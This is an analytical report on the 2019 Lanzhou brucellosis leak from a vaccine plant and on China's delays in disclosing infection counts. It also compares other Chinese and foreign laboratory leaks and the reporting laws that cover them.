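Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020) states flatly that the company "initially covered up the leak", but does not explain who knew what, or when. The charge is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it.

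The plant's staff could have seen that the disinfectant was out of date, because the expiry date is printed on the label. Investigators named the first and last days of its use, which suggests that stock or production records existed, but they did not explain why the period ended on 20 August. Staff might have noticed nothing if the workshop had merely finished a production run, but if they had opened a fresh supply, somebody might well have seen that the old one had expired. The company's safety committee later cited its rules on warehouse stock, among others, when it ordered the plant to close the workshop, so the company evidently thought that stock control was part of the problem.

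Even a worker who noticed the expired disinfectant might not have realised that live bacteria had escaped, let alone that anyone was ill. Eight people at the plant later tested positive, but Caixin's figure for them dates from the end of February 2020 and does not show when they first felt unwell. *Gansu Health Commission Report On Brucellosis Outbreak At Veterinary Research Institute* (2019), a blog post with a partial translation of the December notice, questioned why a licensed manufacturer would use expired disinfectant and not realise that it was contaminating its neighbours. The notice did not explain this or mention any report from the plant to a regulator, and it traced the affair back to the students' blood tests.

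The parent company's announcements to investors are easier to follow. China Animal Husbandry Industry's *关于兰州布鲁氏菌抗体阳性事件补偿赔偿工作进展情况的公告* (2020), a stock-exchange filing about compensation, lists them. The first is dated 27 December 2019, the day after the official notice and twenty days after the workshop stopped. The company could argue that the closure hardly mattered to shareholders. Gelonghui's *蘭州廠的相關獸用疫苗產品批准文號被註銷及撤銷* (2020) reports that the workshop's products brought in 9.18 million yuan in 2018, only 1.62% of the plant's revenue, and sold at a loss.

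Two more filings, about the workshop and its licences, followed in mid-January. The company apologised in February. The list has no further entries until 16 September 2020, the day after the city published a new count, although the company writes in the same filing that it had disclosed developments continuously.

### The notice of 26 December

The provincial health and agriculture departments and the city government issued their joint notice at 10 p.m. on a Thursday. It identified the plant, the dates and the expired disinfectant. This account of the cause was fairly frank, and nobody has seriously challenged its main points since. The problem was what officials told the public about how many people were affected.

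They reported that 671 tests at the institute had found antibodies in 181 people, only one of whom had symptoms. At Lanzhou University, they had found another 22 positives in 3,365 tests. Newspapers kept quoting the total of 203 infections until September. Almost nobody in the flats had been tested when that total was reported, so it did not show how large the outbreak was.

In answers at the end of the notice, the officials nevertheless predicted that not many people around the plant would test positive, reasoning that the wind could not have carried the droplets far and the dose was low. By their own figures, 27% of the tests at the institute had come back positive. Caixin counted eight housing compounds with more than 10,000 residents within 500 metres of the plant, about as close as the institute is.

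Officials' explanation of the university infections was also odd. Six of the 22 infected people there had visited the veterinary institute in July. Officials attributed the other 16 infections to the normal level of brucellosis in the district, where 2.24% of people tested in 2018 had antibodies. But that survey covered high-risk groups, such as people who rear or slaughter livestock. Students and lecturers unsurprisingly had a lower rate, so the comparison does little to show where their infections came from.

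The claim that 180 of the 181 people at the institute had no symptoms is also somewhat doubtful. In an earlier sheep-vaccination campaign in Gansu, 51 workers caught a vaccine strain, and 48 of them had fatigue and sweating, according to Liu and colleagues. Those workers handled the vaccine directly and may have received a larger dose than people at the institute, so the claim isn't impossible. But officials used it to reassure a neighbourhood whose older residents and small children they had not yet examined. They wrote that the bacteria would fade from the body within three to six months and that people without symptoms needed no treatment.

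The notice ended its list of next steps with a promise to publish progress at any time.

### Nine months without a count

The next day a notice went up on the gate of a compound less than 100 metres from the plant's front door, advising residents to take a free brucellosis test by 4 January. Caixin's *Fear of Brucellosis Outbreak Drains Holiday Cheer in Lanzhou* (2020) described queues tens of metres long outside a hospital laboratory on New Year's Day, when about 1,000 people went for tests at eleven designated hospitals and clinics. It also noted that officials had announced the tests without explaining what risk the neighbours faced. An official of the city's disease-control centre told Caixin that a positive result did not necessarily mean infection.

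Caixin later found that by the end of February about 20,000 people in Lanzhou had been tested and more than 3,000 were positive. Those who tested positive included 213 people from the veterinary institute, eight from the plant, more than 2,500 who lived in the nearby neighbourhoods and over 150 who lived farther away. Most of the infected people were ordinary residents, whom the December count had left out. The authorities published news about the plant, such as the loss of its licence in January, but none of these figures, and the city gave no new tally until September.

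Testing also almost stopped after February. The city had tested 21,847 people by 14 September, not many more than Caixin's estimate for the end of February. Officials had therefore probably known about most of the 3,245 confirmed positives for six months when that figure came out.

Covid-19 accounts for some of what went wrong. The epidemic took over Chinese hospitals early in 2020, when people infected in Lanzhou most needed antibiotics. One resident, whom Caixin calls Liu Ming, left hospital after a week of free treatment because he was worried about the virus. Wang Yiyi, who had been in pain since September, stopped seeing doctors and taking medicine. The epidemic also gave officials and journalists something more urgent to attend to. But it is a poor explanation for the missing count, because laboratories had already done the tests and publishing the totals needed no doctors or hospital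 beds. People close to the local authorities told Caixin that the city government issued an internal report on compensation in March, so its staff found time to work on the leak.

Patients also complained that doctors seemed reluctant to diagnose brucellosis, especially once Covid-19 had spread. Under national standards from 2019, a diagnosis depends on the patient's possible exposure, symptoms and laboratory results. A person who lived beside the plant, had months of joint pain and tested positive would seem to meet all three requirements. A doctor at the Lanzhou No. 2 Hospital told Caixin that it had admitted about 100 residents in late December, all with fairly severe symptoms. The hospital recorded them as infected with the bacteria, based on antibody tests, but did not diagnose brucellosis.

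Doctors may have had innocent reasons to be cautious about diagnosing brucellosis, since it resembles flu and rheumatism and the antibiotics can harm the liver and kidneys. Mao Xiaorong, an infectious-disease specialist who took part in the government's consultations, said that the patients she examined had mild symptoms and that some had overreacted psychologically, but that she couldn't speak for all patients. Caixin did not report any order telling doctors to withhold diagnoses. Ignorance of the disease is a less convincing explanation, because officials had announced in December that they had trained medical staff across the city to deal with it.

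Doctors mostly prescribed medicine for pain or fever to patients without a diagnosis. Patients who wanted antibiotics anyway had to sign a form accepting the risk of side effects, which infuriated some of them because they had not chosen to inhale the bacteria. Doctors told one woman, who was two months pregnant when she tested positive in January, that the birth would carry risks. She told Caixin in June that she had had an abortion.

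In July the authorities asked people who had tested positive to take a second test. By mid-September, none of the residents had received the results.

### Caixin's investigation and the rising count

On the afternoon of 14 September 2020, Caixin published an investigation based on interviews with 40 residents who had tested positive. Nearly half still had symptoms a year after the leak, and only two had an official diagnosis of brucellosis. The sample was small, and people who felt ill were probably more willing to talk to a journalist, so the proportion can't be generalised to everyone infected. Even so, about twenty people with lasting symptoms were hard to reconcile with an official account in which one person out of 181 had been ill.

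The city's health commission gave its own figures the following evening. China Animal Husbandry's shares had fallen by almost 10% that day before the notice came out, so investors were reacting to the magazine, not the government. *China's Lanzhou Reports Over 3,200 Brucellosis Cases Due to Vaccine Lab Fumes* (Zhang, 2020) records a 0.3% recovery in the share price the next day.

| Date of the figures | People tested | Antibody-positive | Share positive | How the public learned |
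|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2019 | About 4,000, at the institute and university | 203 | 5% | Official notice, 26 December |
| End of February 2020 | About 20,000 | More than 3,000 | About 15% | Caixin, 14 September |
| 14 September 2020 | 21,847 | 3,245 | 14.9% | City notice, 15 September |
| 5 November 2020 | 55,725 | 6,620 | 11.9% | City briefing, same day |
| 30 November 2020 | 68,571 | 10,528 | 15.4% | City briefing, 3 December |

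Caixin implies that its article forced the city to disclose the figure, though it has an interest in that conclusion. The authorities had been planning compensation since March and retesting people since July, so they were probably going to announce something anyway. But they had gone half a year without releasing a figure, then released one within about a day of the article. The number of people tested had also barely grown for more than six months, then rose by almost 34,000 in the seven weeks after the article. The most reasonable reading is that the article determined the date of the disclosure and contributed a good deal to the wider testing that followed.

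The September announcement came nearly thirteen months after the leak had ended, but officials repeated the earlier reassurance that symptoms would go away naturally in three to six months, according to Sixth Tone's *Over 3,200 People Test Positive for Brucellosis in Gansu, Officials Say* (2020).

By 5 November the city had tested 97.5% of the people in Yanchang Road, the worst-hit subdistrict, according to Global Times' *Eight people punished for Lanzhou brucellosis incident that so far infects 6,620* (2020). The number of people testing positive still rose by another 3,908 within a month, to 10,528. The city's explanation was that it had begun testing workers, temporary residents and people who used to live or work in the area, according to Global Times' *10,528 residents test positive for brucellosis in Lanzhou after Brucella leakage* (2020).

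This explains why there were more people to test, but not why so many of them were positive. The published totals imply that 30% of the 12,846 people added in November had antibodies, compared with 10% of those added between September and early November. People who worked close to the plant may have had heavier exposure than people living on the edge of the subdistrict. Or there may have been a backlog, since the provincial laboratory had to confirm every positive result, and some people tested in October may have entered the count only in late November. The city did not break the figures down, so it's impossible to tell.

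### What the 10,528 people had

On 16 September 2020, three publications described the same 3,245 people in three different ways. Caixin called them patients infected with brucellosis, and Zhang wrote that they had "fallen sick" with it. The text of the National Health Commission's *Lanzhou provides compensation, treatment to brucella patients* (2020) is the most accurate of the three, because it reported only that they had tested positive for an antibody, although its headline calls them patients.

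The number of positive antibody tests can overstate or understate how many people the leak infected. Some positives may have been unrelated to the plant, because brucellosis is common in Gansu, but there can't have been very many of these. Even if Lanzhou residents had antibodies as often as the district's high-risk groups did in 2018, that would account for only about 1,500 of the 10,528 positives, and most city dwellers have far less contact with livestock. But officials said that antibodies usually start to decline after three to six months, and many people took their first test more than a year after the release, so some who had been infected will have tested negative.

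The September figures may contain an example. Of the 4,646 people who first tested positive, 1,401 were negative in a second test and dropped out of the confirmed count. If the second test rechecked the same blood sample, they may never have had the infection. If it was the July retest, their antibodies could have faded. The authorities must have thought this had happened to some people, since they later offered compensation to those who had tested positive before 16 July and negative afterwards.

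The number who fell ill is much less certain. The city reported that 126 patients had received treatment by 4 November, and a month later it reported 1,604. Treatment may have expanded quickly, or the city may have begun to count people who had only had a consultation. The larger number is only 15% of those with antibodies, but it is far more than one person with symptoms.

It is not publicly known which vaccine strain escaped. The plant's two strains were S2, which comes from a *Brucella* species found in pigs, and A19, which comes from one found in cattle. Dhawan and colleagues say that A19 escaped. Liu and colleagues list the outbreak under S2 in a table but write in their text that nobody has published which strain it was. They add that no officially approved test can tell a vaccine infection from a natural one, so the antibody counts cannot identify the strain. The plant's production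 records should show what was in the tanks in those four weeks, and investigators presumably looked at them.

The answer matters because officials based their reassurance on the vaccine strains being weak. Liu and colleagues are less comfortable about S2, partly because it made the Gansu vaccination workers ill. They want more research on how it affects humans.

Dhawan and colleagues also state that transmission continued for at least twelve months after the plant lost its licence. They probably misread the rising count. The count rose because the city kept testing more people, and antibodies found in November 2020 could easily date from August 2019. The disease almost never passes between people. *Bacteria infects 6,620 after faulty disinfection* (Wang, 2020) reports that the workshop had stopped and that disease-control staff found no *Brucella* when they sampled the area. Showing that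 transmission continued would require people who tested negative in the winter and positive later, and no such results have appeared.

There is slightly better reason to ask whether the release lasted longer than four weeks. Liu Ming bought his flat in 2017 but did not move in until October 2019, according to a photo caption in Caixin's investigation. He tested positive in January and had had back pain since November. If his exposure began when he moved in, bacteria were still in the air, or somewhere in the neighbourhood, after the official end date of 20 August. He may equally have visited the flat that summer to get it ready, or lived elsewhere in the area. One man's case isn't enough to overturn the official dates, but the workshop kept operating until December, and the authorities never published their evidence for the end date.

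Dhawan and colleagues call the Lanzhou outbreak the largest on record to come from a laboratory. But they also trace a 1995 epidemic of a horse virus in Venezuela and Colombia to a laboratory, and that epidemic had at least 100,000 human cases. They report no deaths in Lanzhou.

### Licences and punishments

The province revoked the plant's licence to make brucellosis vaccine on 13 January 2020, five weeks after the workshop stopped. Two days later the agriculture ministry withdrew its approval of both vaccines. It also cancelled the approvals of seven other products from the same workshop. The plant kept making its other vaccines, so reports, including Zhang's, that the whole factory closed in December 2019 are wrong. The company had the workshop torn down in October 2020.

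Officials presented moving the plant out of the city as a further remedy. At the November briefing, a deputy mayor promised to press the company to move faster and so "eliminate the source of hidden dangers". But the company's board had approved the move in 2018, a year before the leak, at a planned cost of 1.17 billion yuan. The details are in China Animal Husbandry Industry's *关于兰州生物药厂新厂区获得《兽药生产许可证》和《兽药 GMP 证书》的公告* (2021), a filing about the new site's licences. One purpose of the move was to meet stricter biosafety standards for makers of animal vaccines. The new site passed its inspection in November 2020 and soon had a licence to make foot-and-mouth vaccine.

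The process of assigning blame began in January 2020 and led on 5 November to penalties for eight people at the plant, including its head. The penalties ranged from warnings to the loss of their posts. The city's agriculture bureau announced them without explaining what each person had done. None of the eight worked for a government department. The penalties were for the accident, and the city did not announce any discipline for keeping the test results from the public. In Beijing in 2004, by contrast, the head of the national disease-control agency lost his job, and the charges included a failure to report illnesses.

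### Compensation

Residents received compensation offers at the start of October 2020. Caixin's *Most Infection Victims in Factory Negligence Case to Get $1,115 or Less* (2020) sets out the terms. People who tested positive before 16 July and negative later would get 3,785.64 yuan, made up of 3,000 yuan for distress, three days' lost earnings and 150 yuan for travel. Those who tested positive both times but whom health experts judged unharmed would get double that, 7,571 yuan. A third group, with what the scheme called adverse reactions, could claim more. The most seriously affected, including people left with disabilities, would receive 24,454 yuan for each of five to twenty years, depending on their age. The family of someone who died could claim 38,668 yuan, less than two years of the disability payment.

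The sum a person received therefore depended largely on the experts, and the authorities did not tell residents who the experts were. Doctors had told one woman in March that she would have brucellosis for life. Her blood still contained high levels of antibodies in July, but the experts put her in the unharmed group.

Anyone who accepted the money also had to give up all further claims and keep the terms secret. Giving up further claims was a serious condition because brucellosis can flare up years later, and a 30-year-old victim told Caixin that they would refuse to sign because of it. The secrecy clause discouraged the people who knew most about the illness from talking about how the company had treated them.

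Only 337 people had signed by 5 November, according to Sixth Tone's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Patients to Receive Payouts From Factory*. On 24 November the plant added an agreement in which it accepted direct responsibility and promised free treatment, lifelong care and more money if the leak caused further harm. By 2 December, 3,244 people had signed. Some residents still wondered how they would prove, years later, that an illness came from the leak.

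China Animal Husbandry Industry put the value of those agreements at 24.17 million yuan. The average was about 7,450 yuan, slightly less than the standard payment for people in the unharmed group, so very few of those who signed can have qualified for the large sums. The company's estimate of the total cost rose with the count, from 35 million yuan in October to about 80 million in December. The December estimate equaled almost nine years of the workshop's sales at the 2018 level.

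Some students at the veterinary institute considered legal action, but a lawyer warned them that a lawsuit would be difficult and bring little money. They also had a career reason to keep quiet. Industry rules bar people with a history of animal-borne disease from veterinary and livestock jobs, so a public record of the infection could have kept them from entering the field. If anyone sued the company, the outcome is not widely known.

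Medical research has added little since. In 2022 Liu and colleagues noted that details of the patients' condition were still unpublished. Dhawan and colleagues, writing in January 2026, still found no official clinical data. They mention a study of 96 people who developed antibodies without symptoms, but that study gives neither the total number of patients nor any follow-up.

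## Reporting law for laboratories and other Chinese leaks, 2004 to 2026

In November 2004, four months after the health ministry published its findings on the Beijing virology institute, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a regulation on the biosafety of pathogen laboratories. Parts of it look like a response to the failures there. If a worker develops symptoms that fit a dangerous microbe used in the laboratory, the head of the laboratory must tell the institution's infection-control staff and send someone to hospital with the patient. The patient must tell the doctors which microbes he or she has recently handled. These rules would have helped with the two people who fell ill in February 2004, because both had worked with the SARS virus. They would have helped less with Song, the student, because she was studying a common chest virus and would truthfully have told her doctors so.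 The head of her laboratory might still have had to report her pneumonia.

### Two hours, once somebody confirms a leak

The infection-control staff must then investigate. If they confirm an infection or a leak, the institution has two hours to tell its parent body and the county's health or veterinary department. The department then has two hours to tell the county government and its own superiors, including the national ministry. The county government has two hours to tell the city, the city two hours to tell the province, and the province one hour to tell the ministry. A report should therefore reach the ministry within four hours through the departments and within nine through the governments. Hospitals must separately report any patient infected through laboratory work, also within two hours.

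These deadlines are strict, but they start only when the institution's own staff confirm that something has happened, and the regulation sets no time limit for their investigation. At the Beijing institute, nobody confirmed anything between February and April 2004. The duty to report also covers only "highly pathogenic" microbes, the top two of four official classes. Whether a weakened vaccine strain counts depends on lists that the health and veterinary authorities draw up.

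The penalties give managers a further reason to wait. A laboratory head who fails to report an infection gets a warning and an order to correct the failure, and is dismissed only if the disease spreads or there are other serious consequences. But a head who reports a confirmed infection must expect the laboratory to close while officials investigate. A head who thinks a colleague's fever probably won't spread therefore risks little by keeping quiet.

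The State Council revised the regulation in 2016 and 2018. The 2018 changes mostly concerned licensing and did not alter the two-hour deadlines. Health commission rules on approving dangerous experiments, in force since July 2025, still cite the regulation as part of their legal basis.

### Whether a vaccine factory counts as a laboratory

The 2004 regulation applies to research, teaching, testing, diagnosis "and other activities" with pathogens. It does not mention manufacturing, so the more natural reading is that the Lanzhou plant's fermentation workshop was outside the laboratory rules in 2019, though a lawyer could argue that making a live vaccine is one of the "other activities". The inspections officials cited afterwards were under the manufacturing rules for animal medicines.

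Article 52 of the Biosecurity Law closed this gap by requiring companies to apply the laboratory rules to any production workshop that handles pathogens. The legislature passed the law on 17 October 2020, a month after Lanzhou acknowledged the scale of its outbreak, though the timing may be a coincidence. The law took effect in April 2021. The legislature amended it on 26 April 2024, in a decision that also changed laws on farming technology and the protection of minors, according to the National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024).

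The law forbids anyone with a legal duty to report a disease from concealing it, delaying the report or telling someone else to do either. But its penalties for breaking this rule apply to hospitals, disease-control bodies and their staff. A vaccine company that hides a leak faces the milder sanctions in the 2004 regulation, or whatever penalties other laws provide.

### Duties to report and duties to tell the public

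China has since passed two laws that bear on leaks. The first, in April 2025, revised the infectious disease law. Wang Hesheng, head of the national disease-control agency, had officially explained the draft to legislators in October 2023, saying that Covid-19 had exposed weaknesses in monitoring and early warning. The second, the Public Health Emergency Response Law, passed in September 2025 and took effect that November. The table lists the main reporting duties, including those in the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which governments notify WHO.

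| Rule | Who must report, and what | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory regulation, 2004 | A laboratory's parent institution: a confirmed infection or leak | Its parent body and the county health or veterinary department | 2 hours |
| Infectious disease law, 2025 | A hospital: a suspected SARS patient, or an outbreak of any listed disease | The national online system | 2 hours |
| Infectious disease law, 2025 | A hospital: a single suspected brucellosis patient | The national online system | 24 hours |
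| Emergency response law, 2025 | Any organisation: an actual or possible health emergency on its own premises | The local disease-control centre and the industry's regulator | Immediately |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | A national government: an event that may be an international emergency | WHO | 24 hours after assessing it |

Chinese law puts SARS and brucellosis in the same class of disease, but applies to SARS the stricter rules otherwise reserved for plague and cholera. A doctor must report a single suspected case of SARS within two hours, but has a day to report one of brucellosis. The deadlines become the same only once someone recognises an outbreak.

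The emergency response law is the best fit for a factory like the one in Lanzhou, because it requires an organisation to report an emergency that may have happened, so managers cannot wait for confirmation. It also protects people who report something that turns out to be harmless. But an organisation that conceals an emergency is fined only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and only if the consequences are serious. The Lanzhou plant's owner expected to pay about 80 million yuan in compensation, about 800 times the maximum fine. The threat of disciplinary punishment for the managers responsible probably matters more than the fine.

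None of these laws requires a laboratory or factory to tell its neighbours anything; that duty belongs to the authorities. Under the Biosecurity Law, members of a national coordination body publish information about major incidents. The body includes the health, agriculture and foreign ministries and the military. Other departments and local governments publish the rest. The law sets no deadline for publication, and anything that counts as a state secret falls under the secrecy law instead.

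The 2025 infectious disease law is more demanding. During an outbreak, the local disease-control department must "promptly and accurately" publish the name of the disease, how far it has spread, and the numbers of confirmed cases, suspected cases and deaths. This is much more open than the secrecy rules of 2003. But lawmakers gave doctors two hours to report and did not define "promptly" for officials. The required figures also leave out people who have antibodies but no diagnosis. In December 2019, officials described almost everyone with antibodies at the Lanzhou veterinary institute as free of symptoms, so under this law they could have met the requirement by publishing a very small number.

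Disease-control centres can also issue "health risk notices" directly to the public under July 2025 rules reprinted by Huanqiu. A formal warning takes longer because experts and the health department must consider it before the local government decides whether to issue it. A health risk notice would have been enough to tell people near the Lanzhou plant to get a blood test.

People who go public have less protection than people who report to the authorities. The infectious disease law lets officials fine an individual up to 1,000 yuan for deliberately spreading false information about an outbreak, and the police can impose other penalties. The word "deliberately" should protect people who make honest mistakes, but a student who posts a rumour about infected classmates has to trust officials to accept that any error was honest.

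### What governments owe WHO

In April 2004 the International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no treaty duty to report the SARS cases in Beijing, but it told WHO within a day.

The present version, in force since 2007, makes even one case of SARS notifiable. For most other events, a government must consider whether the event is serious, is unusual or unexpected, could spread across borders, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, it must notify WHO. Events that start in a laboratory are not exempt. The Lanzhou leak was certainly unusual, and more than 10,000 infections look serious, so it arguably qualified even though brucellosis rarely spreads between people. But governments make the assessment themselves, and China's first figures from Lanzhou would have made the outbreak look mild. WHO can ask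 a government to verify a newspaper report, but it cannot send inspectors without the government's consent.

### Harbin, Gansu and Chongqing

Three smaller groups of brucellosis infections became public more quietly. They are borderline cases because there is no clear evidence that the bacteria spread from a laboratory or factory to the public in any of them.

Veterinary students at Northeast Agricultural University in Harbin worked on goats that nobody had checked for disease, in classes that began in 2010. Four of the goats had brucellosis, and teachers used them in five practical sessions. Doctors diagnosed 27 students and a lecturer between March and May 2011, according to Liu and colleagues, who list brucellosis as the doctors' initial suspicion. An expert committee set the same treatment for all 28, lasting nearly twelve weeks, and 25 recovered fully. The outbreak became public later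 in 2011, and a Chinese education journal published an article about it that year. Liu and colleagues do not say who first told the public. The two-hour rule probably did not apply, because it was written for laboratories that knowingly handle dangerous microbes, and the university thought its goats were healthy.

The Gansu infections occurred in 51 of the 206 workers who gave sheep the live S2 vaccine in Tianzhu county in November and December 2016. Their symptoms cast doubt on the official account of Lanzhou. The infections came to light in 2017. Liu and colleagues and a later review both rely on an article published in the Chinese journal *Disease Surveillance* in March 2018, more than a year after the vaccination campaign. Officials in Gansu therefore already had evidence that S2 could make people ill when they reassured Lanzhou residents in December 2019 that the plant's strains were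 weak.

The Chongqing case is the best documented and the most similar to Lanzhou. A company there made live brucellosis vaccines from the same two strains, S2 and A19. On 16 December 2020, the city's disease-control centre received a report that 15 of 23 employees had tested positive at an occupational health check. *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that investigators then tested all 140 employees and found antibodies in 61, none of whom had symptoms. The company stopped making vaccines at once and disinfected the site.

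The causes were fairly ordinary. Workers opened containers of bacteria by hand without a protective enclosure. Some took off their goggles when they fogged up, and several packed vaccine without masks or gloves. When orders rose, the company sent untrained office staff to help with packing, and in busy seasons it used its drivers and cleaners on the production line. Nobody had verified that the ozone treatment in the packing room worked, just as nobody had tested the detergents in Beijing. Only four employees, all in the animal laboratory, had never helped with production, and all four tested negative.

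Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work for the disease-control centre that investigated, credit "timely detection" with keeping the outbreak from spreading, but their own figures make this hard to accept. The company began making the vaccine in 2015 and had tested its high-risk workers every year since. Between 2015 and 2020, 101 of 160 tests (63%) were positive. They do not explain why these results led to an investigation only in December 2020. The report reached the centre 13 days after Lanzhou announced its final count. That news may have led someone to look at the results differently, but there is no direct evidence of this.

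It is also uncertain whether any bacteria left the site. The investigators found *Brucella* genetic material in 59 of 67 samples from the production areas and in 2 of 12 from outside them, but this kind of test can detect dead bacteria as well as live ones. The company sterilised its waste water with steam and filtered its exhaust air, so the investigators judged the risk to neighbours relatively low. That is reasonable, but they do not report testing any neighbours, and testing neighbours is how most of the infections in Lanzhou were found.

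The article appeared on 26 October 2022, 679 days after the centre received the report. It does not name the company.

### Journals as a late channel of disclosure

Scientific journals are an important but slow source on leaks in China. Liu and colleagues reviewed eleven laboratory infections at Chinese hospitals between 2006 and 2016. The median gap between the year of infection and the year of the article describing it was two years, and the shortest was one year. A laboratory worker in Hangzhou caught brucellosis in 2009, and the article that Liu and colleagues cite for the case dates from 2020.

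These gaps do not show that hospitals hid the infections from the authorities. Brucellosis is a notifiable disease, and doctors may have reported all of these patients on time. Local newspapers may also have covered some of the cases.

Journal articles from other countries fill the same role. Vives-Soto, Puerta-García and colleagues searched the medical literature worldwide for *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* (2024) and found only five reports of infections at vaccine factories, two of them from China. In a report from Argentina, 21 of 30 employees at vaccine plants had an active infection, but only five remembered an accident. Requiring staff to report accidents would have missed most of those infections, but routine blood tests could have found them.

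Journals provide details that official accounts can lack. Zhou and colleagues explain the failures in Chongqing more fully than officials explained those in Lanzhou, where the public never learned why the plant used expired disinfectant. Vives-Soto and colleagues cite a later study of the Lanzhou leak that used a genetic test specific to the A19 strain and found that strain in samples from patients, a fact missing from the official notices. A19 therefore probably escaped, although this does not rule out that S2 escaped too.

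But an article that appears two years later and omits the company's name is of little use to someone who lives next door. The delay and the omission may also make it easier to publish, because the investigators get credit for their work and the news is unlikely by then to cause anyone much trouble.

### The request for laboratory records from Wuhan

The origin of Covid-19 is unresolved. The virus may have passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, where doctors found the first known cases. Dhawan and colleagues class the pandemic as an outbreak of unknown origin, separate from the confirmed leaks they study. The dispute shows how China has handled records when outsiders suspect a leak with worldwide consequences.

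In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase of research into the origin of Covid-19, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, publicly rejected the plan. WHO then set up a permanent group of outside experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. WHO asked China for genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and biosafety conditions of the city's laboratories. China had not provided them when the group reported in June 2025. The group thought that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that without the laboratory information it could neither properly investigate a leak nor rule one out. China's government maintains that it has shared what it knows and that the search should move to other countries.

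Some of the records should still exist, because the 2004 regulation requires laboratories to keep files on experiments with highly pathogenic microbes for at least 20 years, and to keep health records for the staff who do that work. Files from 2019 should survive until at least 2039 if the microbes were in the top two classes and the laboratories obeyed the rule. Chinese officials could consult them without telling anyone outside the government, and neither Chinese law nor the treaty lets WHO demand them.

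The refusal is weak evidence of a leak. A government that had found something damaging in the files would withhold them, but one that had found nothing might also do so if it regarded the request as an accusation. China also withheld the patient sequences and the market details, which bear on an animal origin as much as on a leak. The refusal is stronger evidence about how much access China gives outside investigators. In 2004, when the ministry had already acknowledged a probable laboratory source, a WHO team entered the Beijing institute nine days after a hospital raised the alarm.

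## What made disclosure fast or slow: Beijing, Lanzhou and leaks abroad

The 28-day delays in Beijing and Lanzhou are not directly comparable because they are counted from different events. In Beijing, 28 days passed between the student's first fever and the health ministry's message to WHO, and for most of that time nobody suspected SARS. In Lanzhou, 28 days passed between the first positive blood tests and the briefing that identified the vaccine plant, and the veterinary institute knew about the infections from the first day.

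### The two cases on one scale

| What the delay measures | Beijing, 2004 | Lanzhou, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known illness or release, to the first official statement | 74 days | 135 days |
| First suspicion, to the first official statement | 3 days | About 3 weeks |
| First positive blood test, to the first official statement | 1 day | 8 days |
| First positive blood test, to an official account of the source | 2 days | 28 days |
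| Positive tests that officials had not published | At least 41 days, for 2 people | About 199 days, for more than 3,000 people |
| First official statement, to the full count | 70 days | 363 days |

The first row counts from 8 February 2004 for Beijing, when the two laboratory workers reportedly fell ill, and from 24 July 2019 for Lanzhou, when the plant began using expired disinfectant. The Lanzhou leak ended on 20 August, 108 days before the first official statement and 128 days before the briefing. Suspicion first arose from the nurse's chest X-ray on 19 April in Beijing and from the infected mice in mid-November in Lanzhou.

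Lanzhou was slower on every row of the table, by less than a factor of two before anyone suspected a problem and by much more once a laboratory had a positive result. In Beijing, the ministry classed the nurse as a suspected SARS case, told WHO and let the state press report it, all on 22 April, according to CIDRAP's *Suspected SARS case reported in Beijing*. China Daily (2004) reported the same day that the ministry had also informed Hong Kong and Macao.

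China officially confirmed the two February infections in Beijing on 1 July, 144 days after the illnesses began. A magazine had reported them after 103 days. The ministry must have had the test results by then, so it waited at least 41 days to confirm the infections.

In Lanzhou, the first official statement, on 6 December, was about the infected researchers, but the 26 December briefing is the better end point for the plant's neighbours. The 199 days start on 29 February 2020 because Caixin dated the first 3,000 positives only to "the end of February". Those positives may have accumulated sooner.

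### Four SARS patients without a laboratory

In the winter before the Beijing outbreak, four people in the southern city of Guangzhou caught SARS outside a laboratory. Their cases are a useful comparison because the disease and the ministry were the same, but no research institute stood to lose from disclosure.

*Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2004) reports that the first patient, a television producer, fell ill on 16 December 2003 and that the ministry told WHO on 26 December. The second, a waitress, felt unwell on 25 December. A hospital isolated her on 31 December, and the authorities announced her case on 8 January, according to WHO. The fourth was a hospital director surnamed Liu. According to the US newspaper Southeast Missourian, experts in Guangzhou diagnosed him as a suspected case on 24 January and the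 ministry heard two days later, but the news agency Xinhua announced the case only after he had recovered and gone home.

The ministry reported the first natural case ten days after the patient fell ill, compared with 28 days for the Beijing student, probably because hospitals in Guangdong were watching for SARS. Once doctors recognised the disease, however, Beijing was if anything quicker to announce the laboratory outbreak. The ministry may not yet have traced the infection to one of its own laboratories when it announced the nurse's case. But it acknowledged the link the next day, so fear of embarrassment cannot have delayed that admission for long.

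### Leaks abroad

| Leak | First to notice | Time to the first official statement |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, SARS, August 2003 | Probably hospital doctors | Less than two months |
| Taiwan, SARS, December 2003 | The infected scientist, who saw the spill | At most 16 days |
| Pirbright, England, foot-and-mouth disease, July 2007 | A cattle farm | 8 to 21 days |
| Girona, Spain, brucellosis, described in 1987 | Not known | Not known |
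| Bilthoven, Netherlands, polio, November 2022 | Routine sewage testing | Less than three months |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, anthrax, April 1979 | Staff at the military plant | Up to 14 months, and the statement was false |
| Irkutsk, Russia, suspected plague, September 2026 | Reportedly the worker herself | 7 days |

The two SARS infections most resemble the Beijing case. In Singapore, a graduate student working on West Nile virus caught SARS because the samples also contained SARS virus. Like Song in Beijing, the student was not researching SARS. Dhawan and colleagues list 84 contacts, 32 of them at a hospital, and none fell ill. They do not give the day of the announcement, but the student fell ill in August and the health ministry's report on the laboratory dates from September.

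In Taiwan, a lieutenant-colonel at a military research institute found a leaking bag of laboratory waste. He was in a hurry to travel, so he disinfected the spill badly and without proper protective equipment, then flew to a conference in Singapore. His laboratory had no procedure for reporting incidents. WHO issued a bulletin about him on 17 December.

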